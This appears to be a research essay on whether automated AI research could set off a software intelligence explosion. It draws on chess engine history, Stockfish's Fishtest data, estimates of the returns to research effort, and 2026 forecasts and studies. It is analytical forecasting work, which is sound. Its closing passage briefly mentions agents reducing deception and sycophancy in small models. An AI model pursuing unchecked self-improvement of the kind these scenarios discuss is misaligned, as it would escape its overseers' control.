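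For self-improvement, the growth rate of the output matters less than how much research a given input produces. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an AI's speed at research were proportional to its odds in chess. Let C be its effective compute, which grows through better software alone. At 242 points per tenfold increase, the odds rise as C to the power 242/400, or about 0.6, so

dC/dt = k C^0.6

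The solution grows roughly like T^2.5, which is much faster than Felten's T log T but slower than an exponential. If research speed were proportional to rating points instead, the equation would be Felten's.

An exponent of 1 would give exponential growth, and anything higher would give explosive growth, which keeps speeding up until it meets some limit. The exponent reaches 1 when doubling compute doubles the odds, which takes a gain of 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 Elo points. In Laskos's experiment, Houdini 3 gained more than that from each doubling up to about half a million nodes per move, and less from each doubling beyond. The same engine's exponent would therefore be above 1 at lower levels of compute and below 1 at higher levels. Nobody thinks research depends on chess odds in this way, but the example shows how much Felten's conclusion depends on the assumed link between intelligence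 and research, which the rating record can't establish.

Commenters on Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper raised similar objections. One argued that standard models of economic growth produce accelerating growth even when good ideas become much harder to find, as long as AI can do most economically useful work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. A defender of the paper replied that Thorstad treats diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, not as decisive, and asks for a positive argument strong enough to outweigh them.

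Both points are fair, but adding AI workers usually requires more computers. We therefore can't use the growth models to predict what happens when only software can improve. That depends on the returns to research effort, r, which researchers have tried to estimate from Stockfish's development.

### What evolution suggests

Yudkowsky considered the logarithmic argument in 2013, under the name "intelligence fizzle". He accepted that exponentially more computing gives a fixed chess program only linear gains in search depth and, apparently, in rating. But he pointed to other records that behave differently. Intel's research spending grew exponentially, for example, and the power of its chips doubled faster than the spending did. He concluded that no single law describes the returns on intelligence, and that it is a mistake to pick one historical curve and apply it to AI.

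Yudkowsky's own main evidence was human evolution. If each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, later steps should have taken far longer than earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This argument is about how much evolution each step took and depends little on brain size. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thought we could learn very little from that, because most of the difference probably lies in how the brain works.

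Yudkowsky supported this with population genetics. A mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the population, and needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population size. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 100,000, that is a 6% chance and 768 generations. If later improvements to the brain had brought only a tenth of that advantage, each would have had a 0.6% chance and needed about 7,700 generations. Evolution would have slowed drastically, and he saw no sign of this in the fossil record.

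The evolutionary argument counts against a universal rule of diminishing returns. It is weaker as a guide to AI because, like the argument from chess, it lacks an agreed unit of measurement. Without one, it is hard to establish that the step to *Homo sapiens* was at least comparable in size to the one before it, as the claim that returns did not diminish requires. Reproductive success is an unreliable substitute. Yudkowsky conceded that sexual selection could have given slightly cleverer individuals far more offspring than their abilities alone would have. He also thought that natural selection had probably come to focus more on intelligence over time, which could hide some diminishing returns.

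AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* estimates that chess programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of hardware, and that human brains gain about 300 per doubling in size. In the illustration above, 300 points would mean an exponent of 2.5, well within the explosive range. But AI Impacts calls its calculation very rough, and the calculation relies on a correlation between brain size and ability among people, which may not show what doubling a brain would do.

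### Small advantages

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that diminishing returns can still have large consequences, because a slight edge on each move in chess adds up to almost certain victory. He compares the engine Komodo, rated 3,358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating is 2,882. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If each game is treated as either a win or a loss, Komodo's chance of winning a five-game match is about 99.8%.

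The arithmetic is right, and it is a good argument against assuming that slow growth in ability must be harmless. But it doesn't make self-improvement any faster. Being slightly better wins a chess player the whole prize in a match, but it may only help a researcher reach the same discovery slightly sooner. A company could win its market with a small lead in AI and still find each further improvement harder than the last.

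Gwern also criticises models of diminishing returns that give the AI a fixed amount of computing for each step. He argues that even if each doubling of intelligence takes more computing than the last, a capable AI can acquire more computers. He compares this to evolution, which went from 71 million neurons in a mouse to 86 billion in a human despite what he takes to be steeply diminishing returns. His argument matters for the long-run future of AI, but it doesn't support the case for a software intelligence explosion, which assumes a fixed stock of computers.

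### The same models on two scales

Current measures of AI differ in much the same way as Elo and ExpElo. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one score, has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

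AI progress could look steady when plotted on the index and explosive when plotted as time horizons. The two trends would be compatible if both rates held over the same period, with each doubling of the time horizon corresponding to about four points on the index.

Time horizons are the kind of measure Thorstad asked for, and they are expressed in hours of human work, which is closer to research than chess points are. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so time horizons seem to have recently grown roughly in proportion to it. In chess, even the odds grew more slowly than computing power. The comparison between time horizons and compute is very rough, since it combines two separate estimates, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that exponential inputs give linear progress at best.

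The time horizon still shouldn't replace I in Felten's equation. If long tasks can't be split up, a model that can do ten-hour tasks may be far more than ten times as useful to a laboratory as one limited to one-hour tasks. If they can be split up, it may be only a little more useful. The time horizon also doesn't measure how many tasks the model can work on at once, or how often researchers have to wait for experiments.

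### Was progress in chess smooth?

Whether progress is smooth is a separate question from whether it accelerates. An exponential curve accelerates without jumps, and a field can make a sudden leap without any self-improvement. Forecasters also use chess to judge whether AI is likely to advance in leaps, and the record on this is fairly clear. AI Impacts found no year between 1984 and 2018 in which the top rating on the SSDF list rose by as much as ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The only smaller jump it found worth noting, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress.

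Deep Blue's famous 1997 match against Kasparov is missing from those data because the machine's special hardware kept it off the SSDF list. The study mentions the match only as background. The match would not be good evidence of a jump anyway. Grace points out that Deep Blue's win does not mean it had a higher rating than Kasparov, and six games are far too few to establish one. By the SSDF's ratings, machines passed the best human only in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 against Kasparov's record of 2,851. By this measure, computers took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman.

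Even the results of games would have changed slowly. A program rated 400 points below the champion has an expected score of 9%, which rises to 91% when it is 400 points above. At 50 points a year, that change would take 16 years. This is far more gradual than in Felten's model of error rates, where people switch to the machine as soon as it overtakes them.

Smooth trends also came up in 2021, when Christiano and Yudkowsky debated how quickly AI would take off, with Christiano expecting a more gradual takeoff. That December, he read the chess data as showing that a large enough computing budget could cancel out two decades of software progress, which fits this view. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten objected that defenders of gradual progress can always find a measure that makes it look smooth. DeepMind's Go programs, for example, might well have improved continuously if measured only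 by Elo within the company from 2014 to 2018, but the results seemed sudden to everyone outside the team.

The objection that the measure was picked afterwards to get a straight line has less force for chess than for Go, because chess players adopted Elo ratings long before anyone argued about AI takeoff, and the SSDF published its list throughout the period. But a smooth public record also depends on developers releasing their programs as they improve, and on who does the research. Yudkowsky argued in 2013, about computer chips, that a trend produced by human engineers should bend upwards once the engineers get faster. The SSDF record can't be used to test this, because human programmers led the work on its engines from 1984 to 2018.

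## How much progress extra research effort bought in Stockfish

Stockfish has records of both how fast it improved and how much work the improvement took, while rating lists show only the first. Its developers regularly measure how much stronger the engine has become, and they test proposed changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays thousands of games to check whether a change helps. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho used the two records to estimate how much progress extra research effort produces. Their estimate bears on whether progress would keep speeding up if AI systems improved their own software.

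### A growth model for research

They used an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for productivity in a whole economy:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

- A is the efficiency of the software. For Stockfish, it is the compute-equivalent gain over an early version. The left side of the equation is the growth rate of A.
- E is the research effort going in at a given time, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
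- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is positive, the same effort produces slower percentage growth as the software gets better.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

The values that fit Stockfish best are λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48. With these values, doubling the effort makes efficiency grow 31% faster, since 2^0.39 is 1.31. Once efficiency has doubled, the same effort produces 28% slower growth, so the developers would need about 2.3 times the effort to maintain the old growth rate.

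The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. When effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency can also grow at a steady rate only if the rise in E^λ cancels the fall in A^(−β). This requires λ times the growth rate of effort to equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. In the long run, efficiency therefore grows r times as fast as effort, so each doubling of research effort brings r doublings of efficiency.

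### When the software does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on their own software, using a fixed stock of computers, c. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = cA. The equation becomes

(1/A) × dA/dt = θc^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls. Each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the previous one multiplied by

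2^(β−λ) = 2^(λ(1/r − 1))

If λ = 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last when r = 0.83, and about 4% less time when r = 1.13. With r = 1.13, the doubling times add up to a finite total, about 26 times the length of the first doubling, at which point efficiency in the equation becomes infinite. Real software would reach some limit before then, and r would have to fall below 1 as it approached that limit.

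Over a short period, progress on the two sides of the threshold differs less than the words "explosion" and "fizzle" suggest. If the first doubling took a month, there would be about nine doublings in a year at r = 0.83 and 16 at r = 1.13. In a more pessimistic example from Forethought, with r = 0.7 and no allowance for duplicated work, AI software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year.

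### The estimate

To apply the model to chess, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho converted Stockfish's rating gains into efficiency gains. They assumed that a gain of ΔElo points multiplies efficiency by exp(ΔElo/142.987), which is about 99 points per doubling of compute. This gave them 255 measurements of A. For E, they used the number of tests completed on Fishtest each day, averaged over the previous 30 days.

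Efficiency jumped in 2020, when Stockfish adopted NNUE, a small neural network for scoring positions. This jump could bias the estimates of λ and β in a model that allows only small random fluctuations, so the fitted model also allows occasional large gains. Even so, histories simulated from it rarely contain a jump as big as the one in 2020.

The estimate of r is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. This is only 1.2 standard errors below the threshold of 1, so the data don't rule out a value above it. With normally distributed errors and no prior reason to favour any value, the chance that r exceeds 1 would be about one in eight. In its summary, Epoch AI calls this "some weak evidence" against runaway progress, if research on AI is anything like research on chess engines.

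Dividing the 55% annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency by the 23% annual growth in the number of tests gives an r of 2.4, much higher than the fitted model's 0.825. But this simpler method works only if efficiency growth has settled at its long-run rate. In the fitted model it had not, because with effort growing by 23% a year, efficiency growth would eventually fall from 55% to about 19% a year.

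### Why they trusted chess most

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho also estimated r for four other kinds of software. For each, their only measure of progress was an average growth rate over several years, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject.

| Domain | Time for efficiency to double | Estimate of r | 90% interval | Output growth divided by input growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
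| Stockfish | about 1½ years | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

(The interval for Stockfish is a calculation from the standard error.)

One average growth rate can't determine the equation's several unknowns, so they started from a very wide range of plausible values and used that single observation to narrow it. They could not test whether the equation fitted these fields at all, but they could in chess, because effort and efficiency had moved fairly independently. A model in which the number of tests made no difference fitted significantly worse (p = 0.004). When they fitted both models to the first 80% of the data, the remaining 20% was about 16 times as likely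 under the model that included effort.

That is modest evidence, but more than they found for the US economy, a much better-known case. Economists often measure research there by the number of scientists, which has risen almost in step with productivity. Because the correlation is 0.974, 67 years of data contain about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. The data couldn't even show that the number of scientists had any effect. The estimate of r for the whole economy, about 0.25 to 0.32, therefore relies on assuming that it did.

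The SAT result is the only one whose interval lies entirely above 1, although Epoch AI says in its summary that none of the four is statistically significant. It also has the weakest source, a two-year doubling time that comes from combining the classical rate of hardware progress with Fichte and colleagues' conclusion that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. Grace found progress of 5 to 15% a year in SAT competitions, which would give a ratio of output growth to input growth between 0.6 and 1.7 instead of 4.17.

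The last column also makes the contrast between chess and AI look less meaningful. Chess has higher returns than vision, reinforcement learning or linear programming by the simple ratio, which can be calculated for all five fields. Its estimate is the lowest only because its detailed data allowed a better method. The estimates for vision and reinforcement learning stay close to their simple ratios, as expected when they are based on almost nothing but an average growth rate. Comparing the estimates of 0.8 for chess and 1.4 for vision therefore partly means comparing two methods. With data as good as Stockfish's, the estimates for vision and reinforcement learning might fall too.

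### What the tests and the ratings leave out

Each Fishtest test needs an idea from a developer and computer time from volunteers. The number of tests can rise because developers have more ideas, or because volunteers donate more computer time and developers use it to try more variations of existing ideas. In a software intelligence explosion, only the supply of thinking grows. If half the measured effect of extra tests came from extra computer time, the returns to thinking alone would be half as large, or about 0.4.

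The count also leaves out work done elsewhere, such as ideas from other engines. *Estimating Idea Production* acknowledges that it would be reasonable to count everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. A narrow measure of effort can grow much faster than a broad one when a project is young. If the broader effort grew more slowly than the number of tests, the true r would be higher.

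Causation may also run in the other direction. Volunteers may donate more computer time, and programmers may work more, when Stockfish seems close to a big improvement. The usual remedy is to find a variable that changed the amount of effort without affecting progress in any other way. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho looked for one but didn't find a convincing candidate. They warn that correcting for this problem could overturn their finding that effort mattered at all.

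Whether r is above or below 1 depends even more on the rating conversion. Changing the number of Elo points per doubling changes β in proportion but doesn't affect λ, so r is inversely proportional to that number. At the folklore figure of 70 points per doubling, r would be about 1.17 instead of 0.83, and at about 82 points it would equal 1. The standard error of 0.15 doesn't include this uncertainty, because the calculation treats the conversion rate as exact.

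A fixed rate can also distort the trend. If newer versions gain fewer points per doubling, as they do with plenty of thinking time, counting 99 points as one doubling throughout undercounts recent efficiency gains and exaggerates how quickly ideas became harder to find. Self-play in the Stockfish team's tests could cause the opposite error. These are reasons to treat the estimate as somewhere around 1, the range where its exact value matters most.

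Even a perfect estimate would describe a different feedback loop from the one in the model. In the equation E = cA, A has to measure how much research the software can do on a given computer. Stockfish's efficiency measures how little computation it needs to choose good moves, and choosing better moves doesn't make its programmers any better. Nor does a stronger Stockfish reduce the computing time its own tests need, because the test games run at fixed time limits. Chess can show how quickly one team used up its good ideas, but to apply that result to AI, forecasters have to assume that AI researchers would use up theirs at a similar rate.

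The vision figure measures the compute needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning figure measures the amount of experience a model needs to learn. These figures also don't directly measure the relevant kind of efficiency, which is how many AI researchers a given computer could run.

### How forecasters use the estimates

In its March 2025 report, Forethought listed the chess estimate of 0.8 alongside the others, but gave more weight to vision because it is closer to modern AI. One of its reasons was that the chess programs don't depend on deep learning. This is only partly true of Stockfish, since a neural network produced the biggest jump in the data.

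Forethought also roughly estimated r for algorithms in general. In Sherry and Thompson's data, the median improvement was 28% a year for very large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. The same kind of ratio was almost three times too high for chess.

The report then argued that the figures for AI should be higher, because they omit improvements made after a model's main training and improvements in what models can do. Its best guess was 1 to 4, reduced to 0.5 to 2 for a world where computing power stops growing. It gave a 30 to 60% probability of a software intelligence explosion, provided that AI had fully automated AI research and nobody deliberately slowed it down.

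Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) doesn't use the chess estimate in its calculation of r. It starts from 1.4 for vision and adjusts it in five steps:

1. More efficient training also allows companies to train more capable models, which doubles the figure to 2.8.
2. Improvements after the main training raise it to about 4.
3. Without growth in compute for experiments, it falls to 3.
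4. Researchers also lose the chance to design algorithms for ever larger machines. Progress in image recognition was slower when measured at a fixed level of performance, with a doubling time of 16 months instead of 9, so the figure falls to 1.7.
5. Returns get worse as software approaches its limits, which leaves 1.2.

The fourth step is the adaptation effect that Christiano wanted to measure with old and new chess engines. Most of the other steps are judgements with little data behind them. The adjustments largely cancel out, so the final figure is close to the initial one. The same adjustments would bring the chess estimate to about 0.7, although some of them make little sense for a chess engine. Whether the central estimate is above or below 1 therefore depends on which field the calculation starts from.

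Forethought treats r as very uncertain, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Its simulations give a 60% chance that, after full automation, software alone would bring more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it would bring more than ten.

Ho and Whitfill later made new estimates of r for vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They left chess out, although they mention that it has much better data on progress. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) take their central estimates of r, 1.2 to 1.9, from Ho and Whitfill's work. They calculate that if r stayed in this range after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

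### Can more researchers make up for fixed compute?

All these calculations of r are less useful if research is limited by experiments. A million AI researchers with nowhere to test their ideas might achieve little more than a thousand would. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for missing compute, but if σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits the speed of research however many researchers there are.

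Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, so the amount of compute per employee should show how readily the companies replaced labour with compute. The first version of their model gave a σ of 2.58, which means compute and labour can easily replace each other.

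The second version assumed that useful experiments have to be close to the size of the largest AI models, so each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. It gave an estimate of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data aren't enough to determine which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the result badly wrong.

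In their analysis, if σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion instead requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Even a fixed team of humans would then eventually produce one. Stockfish's β is clearly positive, at 0.48 with a standard error of 0.07. If AI research resembles chess in this respect, and compute can't be replaced, software alone would not produce an explosion.

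A ceiling on the speed of research can still be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example with σ of about 0.83 in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated σ at 0.7 to 0.8 for US research as a whole, with equipment and other research capital in place of compute. If labour and capital have equal weight, these estimates put the ceiling at 5 to 16 times the current speed. A laboratory could make several years of progress in one year before reaching such a ceiling.

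Ho and Whitfill also consider the case in between, where σ is exactly 1. Compute then never stops progress completely, but r must be multiplied by labour's share of the research input. Based on how AI companies divide their research spending, they put compute's share at about two thirds, so all their estimates of r shrink to a third and fall below 1. The treatment of compute can therefore matter more than the choice between chess and vision.

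### Measuring AI research directly

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have got most of what they can from historical data and should run experiments instead. One could randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers, or test whether algorithms found in small training runs still help in large ones. They also doubt that the Jones equation would hold for an enormous number of AI researchers. It describes an economy in which research grows by a few percent a year, and if applied literally to that many researchers it predicts almost instant progress, even though some experiments take weeks to run no matter how many researchers there are.

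Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, changes the equation itself because the Jones model implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace any outstanding researcher, which he finds implausible. He separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from how efficiently it does them, and shows that both have to improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion to occur. He estimates returns of 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency (interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations.

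Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and its rate of progress is the largest source of uncertainty. The Stockfish data measure this kind of progress, and 0.83 is well within his interval. But he takes his figures from research on AI models, not chess. He also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so the 49% doesn't account for the bottleneck that worried Whitfill and Wu.

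METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the report, which would mean AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

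The study quickly changed forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all moved to expecting that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Chess had no part in this change. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had revised the group's model in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The model relies on the length of coding tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue.

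METR's finding is much closer to the question than anything from chess, but it isn't an estimate of r. It covers one company, whose supply of compute was not fixed. Progress can also speed up for a while with r below 1 if AI takes over a growing share of the work. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of METR's conclusions was that it had seen no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic had removed some of the evidence from the public version.

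Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it would keep compounding on a fixed stock of computers depends on r and on how much research can achieve without more compute. Progress doubling in speed is consistent with an r of either 0.83 or 1.13.

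## How chess engine development differs from AI research

Forecasters who estimate AI's returns to research effort from Stockfish's assume that AI research works much like chess engine development. Stockfish's developers have had the same goal since the start and can find out within days whether an idea helps, while AI researchers often have neither a fixed goal nor such quick feedback.

### One change to Stockfish

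On 2 August 2025 the Stockfish project accepted a small change from the contributor FauziAkram. The change restored a check for whether a position is in the engine's table of positions it has already searched, but put the check in a different part of the code. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250802-1350* (2025) reproduces the test results.

A developer starts by editing a copy of Stockfish's source code and submitting it to Fishtest. Patches should be small and contain one idea each, according to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*. Volunteers' computers download and compile the old and new versions, and Stockfish's testing program plays them against each other in the background. Each side has 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, so a game takes about half a minute.

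Fishtest doesn't fix the number of games in advance. It uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses about the size of the gain, a lower bound and an upper bound. As results arrive, it calculates the log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = ln(probability of the results if the gain equals the upper bound / probability if it equals the lower bound)

The change passes if the LLR reaches 2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. This threshold is the natural logarithm of 95/5, so a change whose true effect is exactly at the lower bound has a 5% chance of passing, and one exactly at the upper bound has a 5% chance of failing.

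Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives Stockfish's test bounds as 0 and 2 normalised Elo points for short games and 0.5 and 2.5 for longer ones. Normalised Elo divides an engine's average advantage by the variability of its results. This scale differs from the game-pair Elo that the Stockfish wiki recommends for comparing versions. In a test in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026), a difference of 2.95 normalised points corresponded to 1.5 ordinary Elo points, so the upper bound for short games is about one ordinary point.

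FauziAkram's change passed its first test after 150,240 short games, with 39,305 wins and 38,819 losses, a lead of about 1.1 Elo points. It then passed a second test, with six times as much thinking time, after another 159,120 games and with a lead of about 1.2 points. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, one processor core plays four short games in about two minutes and four long ones in about twelve. The two tests therefore used just over a year of one core's time.

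After a change passes both tests, its developer asks the maintainers to add it to the official code. The maintainers review it and can still refuse it, and they expect a complicated change to bring a significant benefit.

By November 2026 Fishtest had played more than 10.3 billion games and had used over 20,900 years of processor time. The 2023 release notes for Stockfish 16 mention tens of thousands of processor cores, and 10,000 cores can do a year of one core's work in less than an hour.

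Better changes are more likely to pass. The table gives approximate chances calculated from the bounds, assuming that a change has the same normalised gain in short and long games.

| True gain, ordinary Elo | Passes short test | Passes long test | Passes both | Average number of short games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 0.06% | 160,000 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 19% | 9% | 260,000 |
| 1 | 95% | 81% | 77% | 160,000 |
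| 2 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 59,000 |

A useless change passes both tests about once in 1,700 attempts. The tests also reject many small improvements, including nine in ten of those worth half a point.

### Games needed to detect two Elo points

A gain of two Elo points is about what a 1% increase in speed brings in short games, according to *Useful data*. It raises the expected score from 50% to 50.29%, a difference of 0.00288 points per game. If σ is the standard deviation of a single game's result, the standard error of the average after N games is σ/√N. To keep the chance of wrongly accepting a useless change and the chance of missing the real gain at 5% each, the gain has to be 3.29 standard errors, which gives

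N = (3.29 × σ / 0.00288)²

In the May 2026 test, σ was about 0.254, so a fixed-length test would need about 84,000 games. Detecting one point would take four times as many.

Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that Fishtest analyses the two games from each opening as a pair with five possible outcomes. This removes much of the variation caused by openings that favour one side. Treating the games separately would raise σ to 0.358 and the number of games needed to 167,000, so pairing roughly halves the number of games. Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient reduces the average further, to about 59,000.

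Successful tests overstate gains on average, because a patch is more likely to pass when chance has raised its score. The *Fishtest FAQ* warns that the gain measured between two versions is typically smaller than the sum of the estimates for the individual patches. A forecaster who added up those estimates would overstate Stockfish's progress.

### The goal stays the same

The rules of chess don't change, so a patch that helped Stockfish win games in 2015 usually remains useful until something better replaces it. Developers have to test every new idea against the current version, which already contains the earlier improvements. They still repeat some work. In August 2025, Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250804-1258* (2025) recorded the return of a search rule that developers had recently removed as unnecessary. The rule's short test alone took 187,616 games.

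AI developers change their targets much more often than chess engine developers do. They replace tests once models do well on them, and customers may start to want help with long programming tasks instead of short answers. Work that raised a score on the old target may help little with the new one. Chess engine history is therefore likely to overstate how much lasting progress AI companies get from a given amount of work.

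The effect on r, the returns to research effort, is probably the opposite. People who work on one problem for decades use up the easy improvements, while a new problem brings new ones. Ideas would then get harder to find at a slower rate in AI than in chess, and AI's r would be higher. But progress on a new problem contributes to a software intelligence explosion only if it makes AI better at AI research. A company could keep finding easy gains in video generation without speeding up its own researchers.

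### Results are exact and cheap

A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so nobody has to judge how well the engine played. One game costs almost nothing to run. Reliably measuring a small improvement costs more, but at a few cents per core-hour, renting the year of processor time used to test FauziAkram's change would cost a few hundred dollars.

To test an idea for training AI models, researchers have to train a model. They can use a small one to save money, but an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. A company can't repeat its biggest training run dozens of times to see whether one change made a difference.

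Stockfish has a much milder form of the same problem. In August 2025 a developer removed some search rules that others had tuned in short games, because the engine seemed to have lost strength in very long ones. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1730* (2025) shows that the removal passed two tests of more than 53,000 very long games each. The May 2026 change gained strength in very long games but appeared to lose about 1.5 points in short ones, and the project accepted it anyway. Developers can settle such conflicts on Fishtest because even very long games take little enough computing time to play by the tens of thousands.

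Neural networks have made chess development a little more like AI research. The Stockfish 19 release notes mention training on hundreds of billions of positions, so trying a new network can require a substantial training run before the first test game. Once the network is trained, though, developers test it the same way as any other change.

Chess engine experiments take little compute and give exact results, which should make chess progress faster than AI progress for the same number of researchers. This difference therefore also makes chess too optimistic a guide to AI progress. The bias would be largest if AI greatly increased the number of researchers without adding to the compute for experiments.

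### Testing is donated and public

Anyone can read Fishtest's record of past tests, including the failures. The *Fishtest faq* tells developers to check this record before starting a test and suggests a limit of four or five attempts at any one idea. If a useless change has a 5% chance of passing the short test, five independent attempts would give it a 23% chance of passing at least once. Fishtest also checks for computers whose results differ too much from the rest, so a faulty machine is less likely to mislead developers.

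AI companies keep much of their research secret, so several can spend money on the same failed idea without knowing it. A researcher who reads only published successes also can't tell how many attempts they took. This secrecy is another reason to expect the same effort to produce less progress in AI than in chess.

Duplicated work needn't lower r, however. Suppose half of all AI experiments repeat work somebody else has done. In the Jones equation, with Stockfish's λ of 0.39, halving the useful effort slows progress by about 24%, since 2^(−0.39) is 0.76. But if the duplicated share stays at one half, doubling the total effort still doubles the useful effort, so r stays the same. Duplication lowers r only if the duplicated share grows as more researchers join. AI agents within one company could share every result, as Stockfish's developers do, so this difference between AI research and chess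 engine development may shrink as companies automate more of their research.

Relying on donated processor time can also limit how many experiments chess developers run. The Stockfish project still asks for processor time in its release notes, and in its guide it asks developers not to run too many tests at once. An AI company with a promising idea can buy more computing, so it may turn money into experiments faster than a chess project can.

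### Where AI research resembles chess

A reader of *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* objected that neural networks had made old chess progress irrelevant. Christiano replied that better network designs and training methods are still related to better forms of search. If doubling research effort doubled performance in several fields, he would take that as evidence about neural networks too. His argument is strongest for the parts of AI research where a program can check each result, such as making code faster or reducing the time needed to reach a fixed score.

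Stockfish's developers already automate some work of this kind. To tune numerical settings, Fishtest shifts each one slightly up in one copy of the engine and down in the other, then lets the copies play two games. It updates each setting by

new value = old value + c × r × (wins − losses)

where c is the size of the shift and r here is a step size, unrelated to the returns to research. Both shrink as the tuning continues. A developer chooses the settings, and the tuned engine normally has to pass the usual tests.

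Coding agents now run a broader version of this loop, in which they also choose what to change. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used one to improve nanochat, a small language model project. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 improvements, which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to Latent.Space (2026) in *AINews*. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a variant of Karpathy's system on Liquid, the company's software for generating web pages, and Willison (2026) reports that Liquid then ran 53% faster. Lütke also tried the method on an AI model, whose performance improved by 19% after 37 experiments in one night, according to Fortune (2026).

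Other 2026 results suggest that this goes beyond small adjustments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. This matters for the comparison with chess because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them, which partly offsets their cost.

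In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They report that the agents reduced all ten, and that the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

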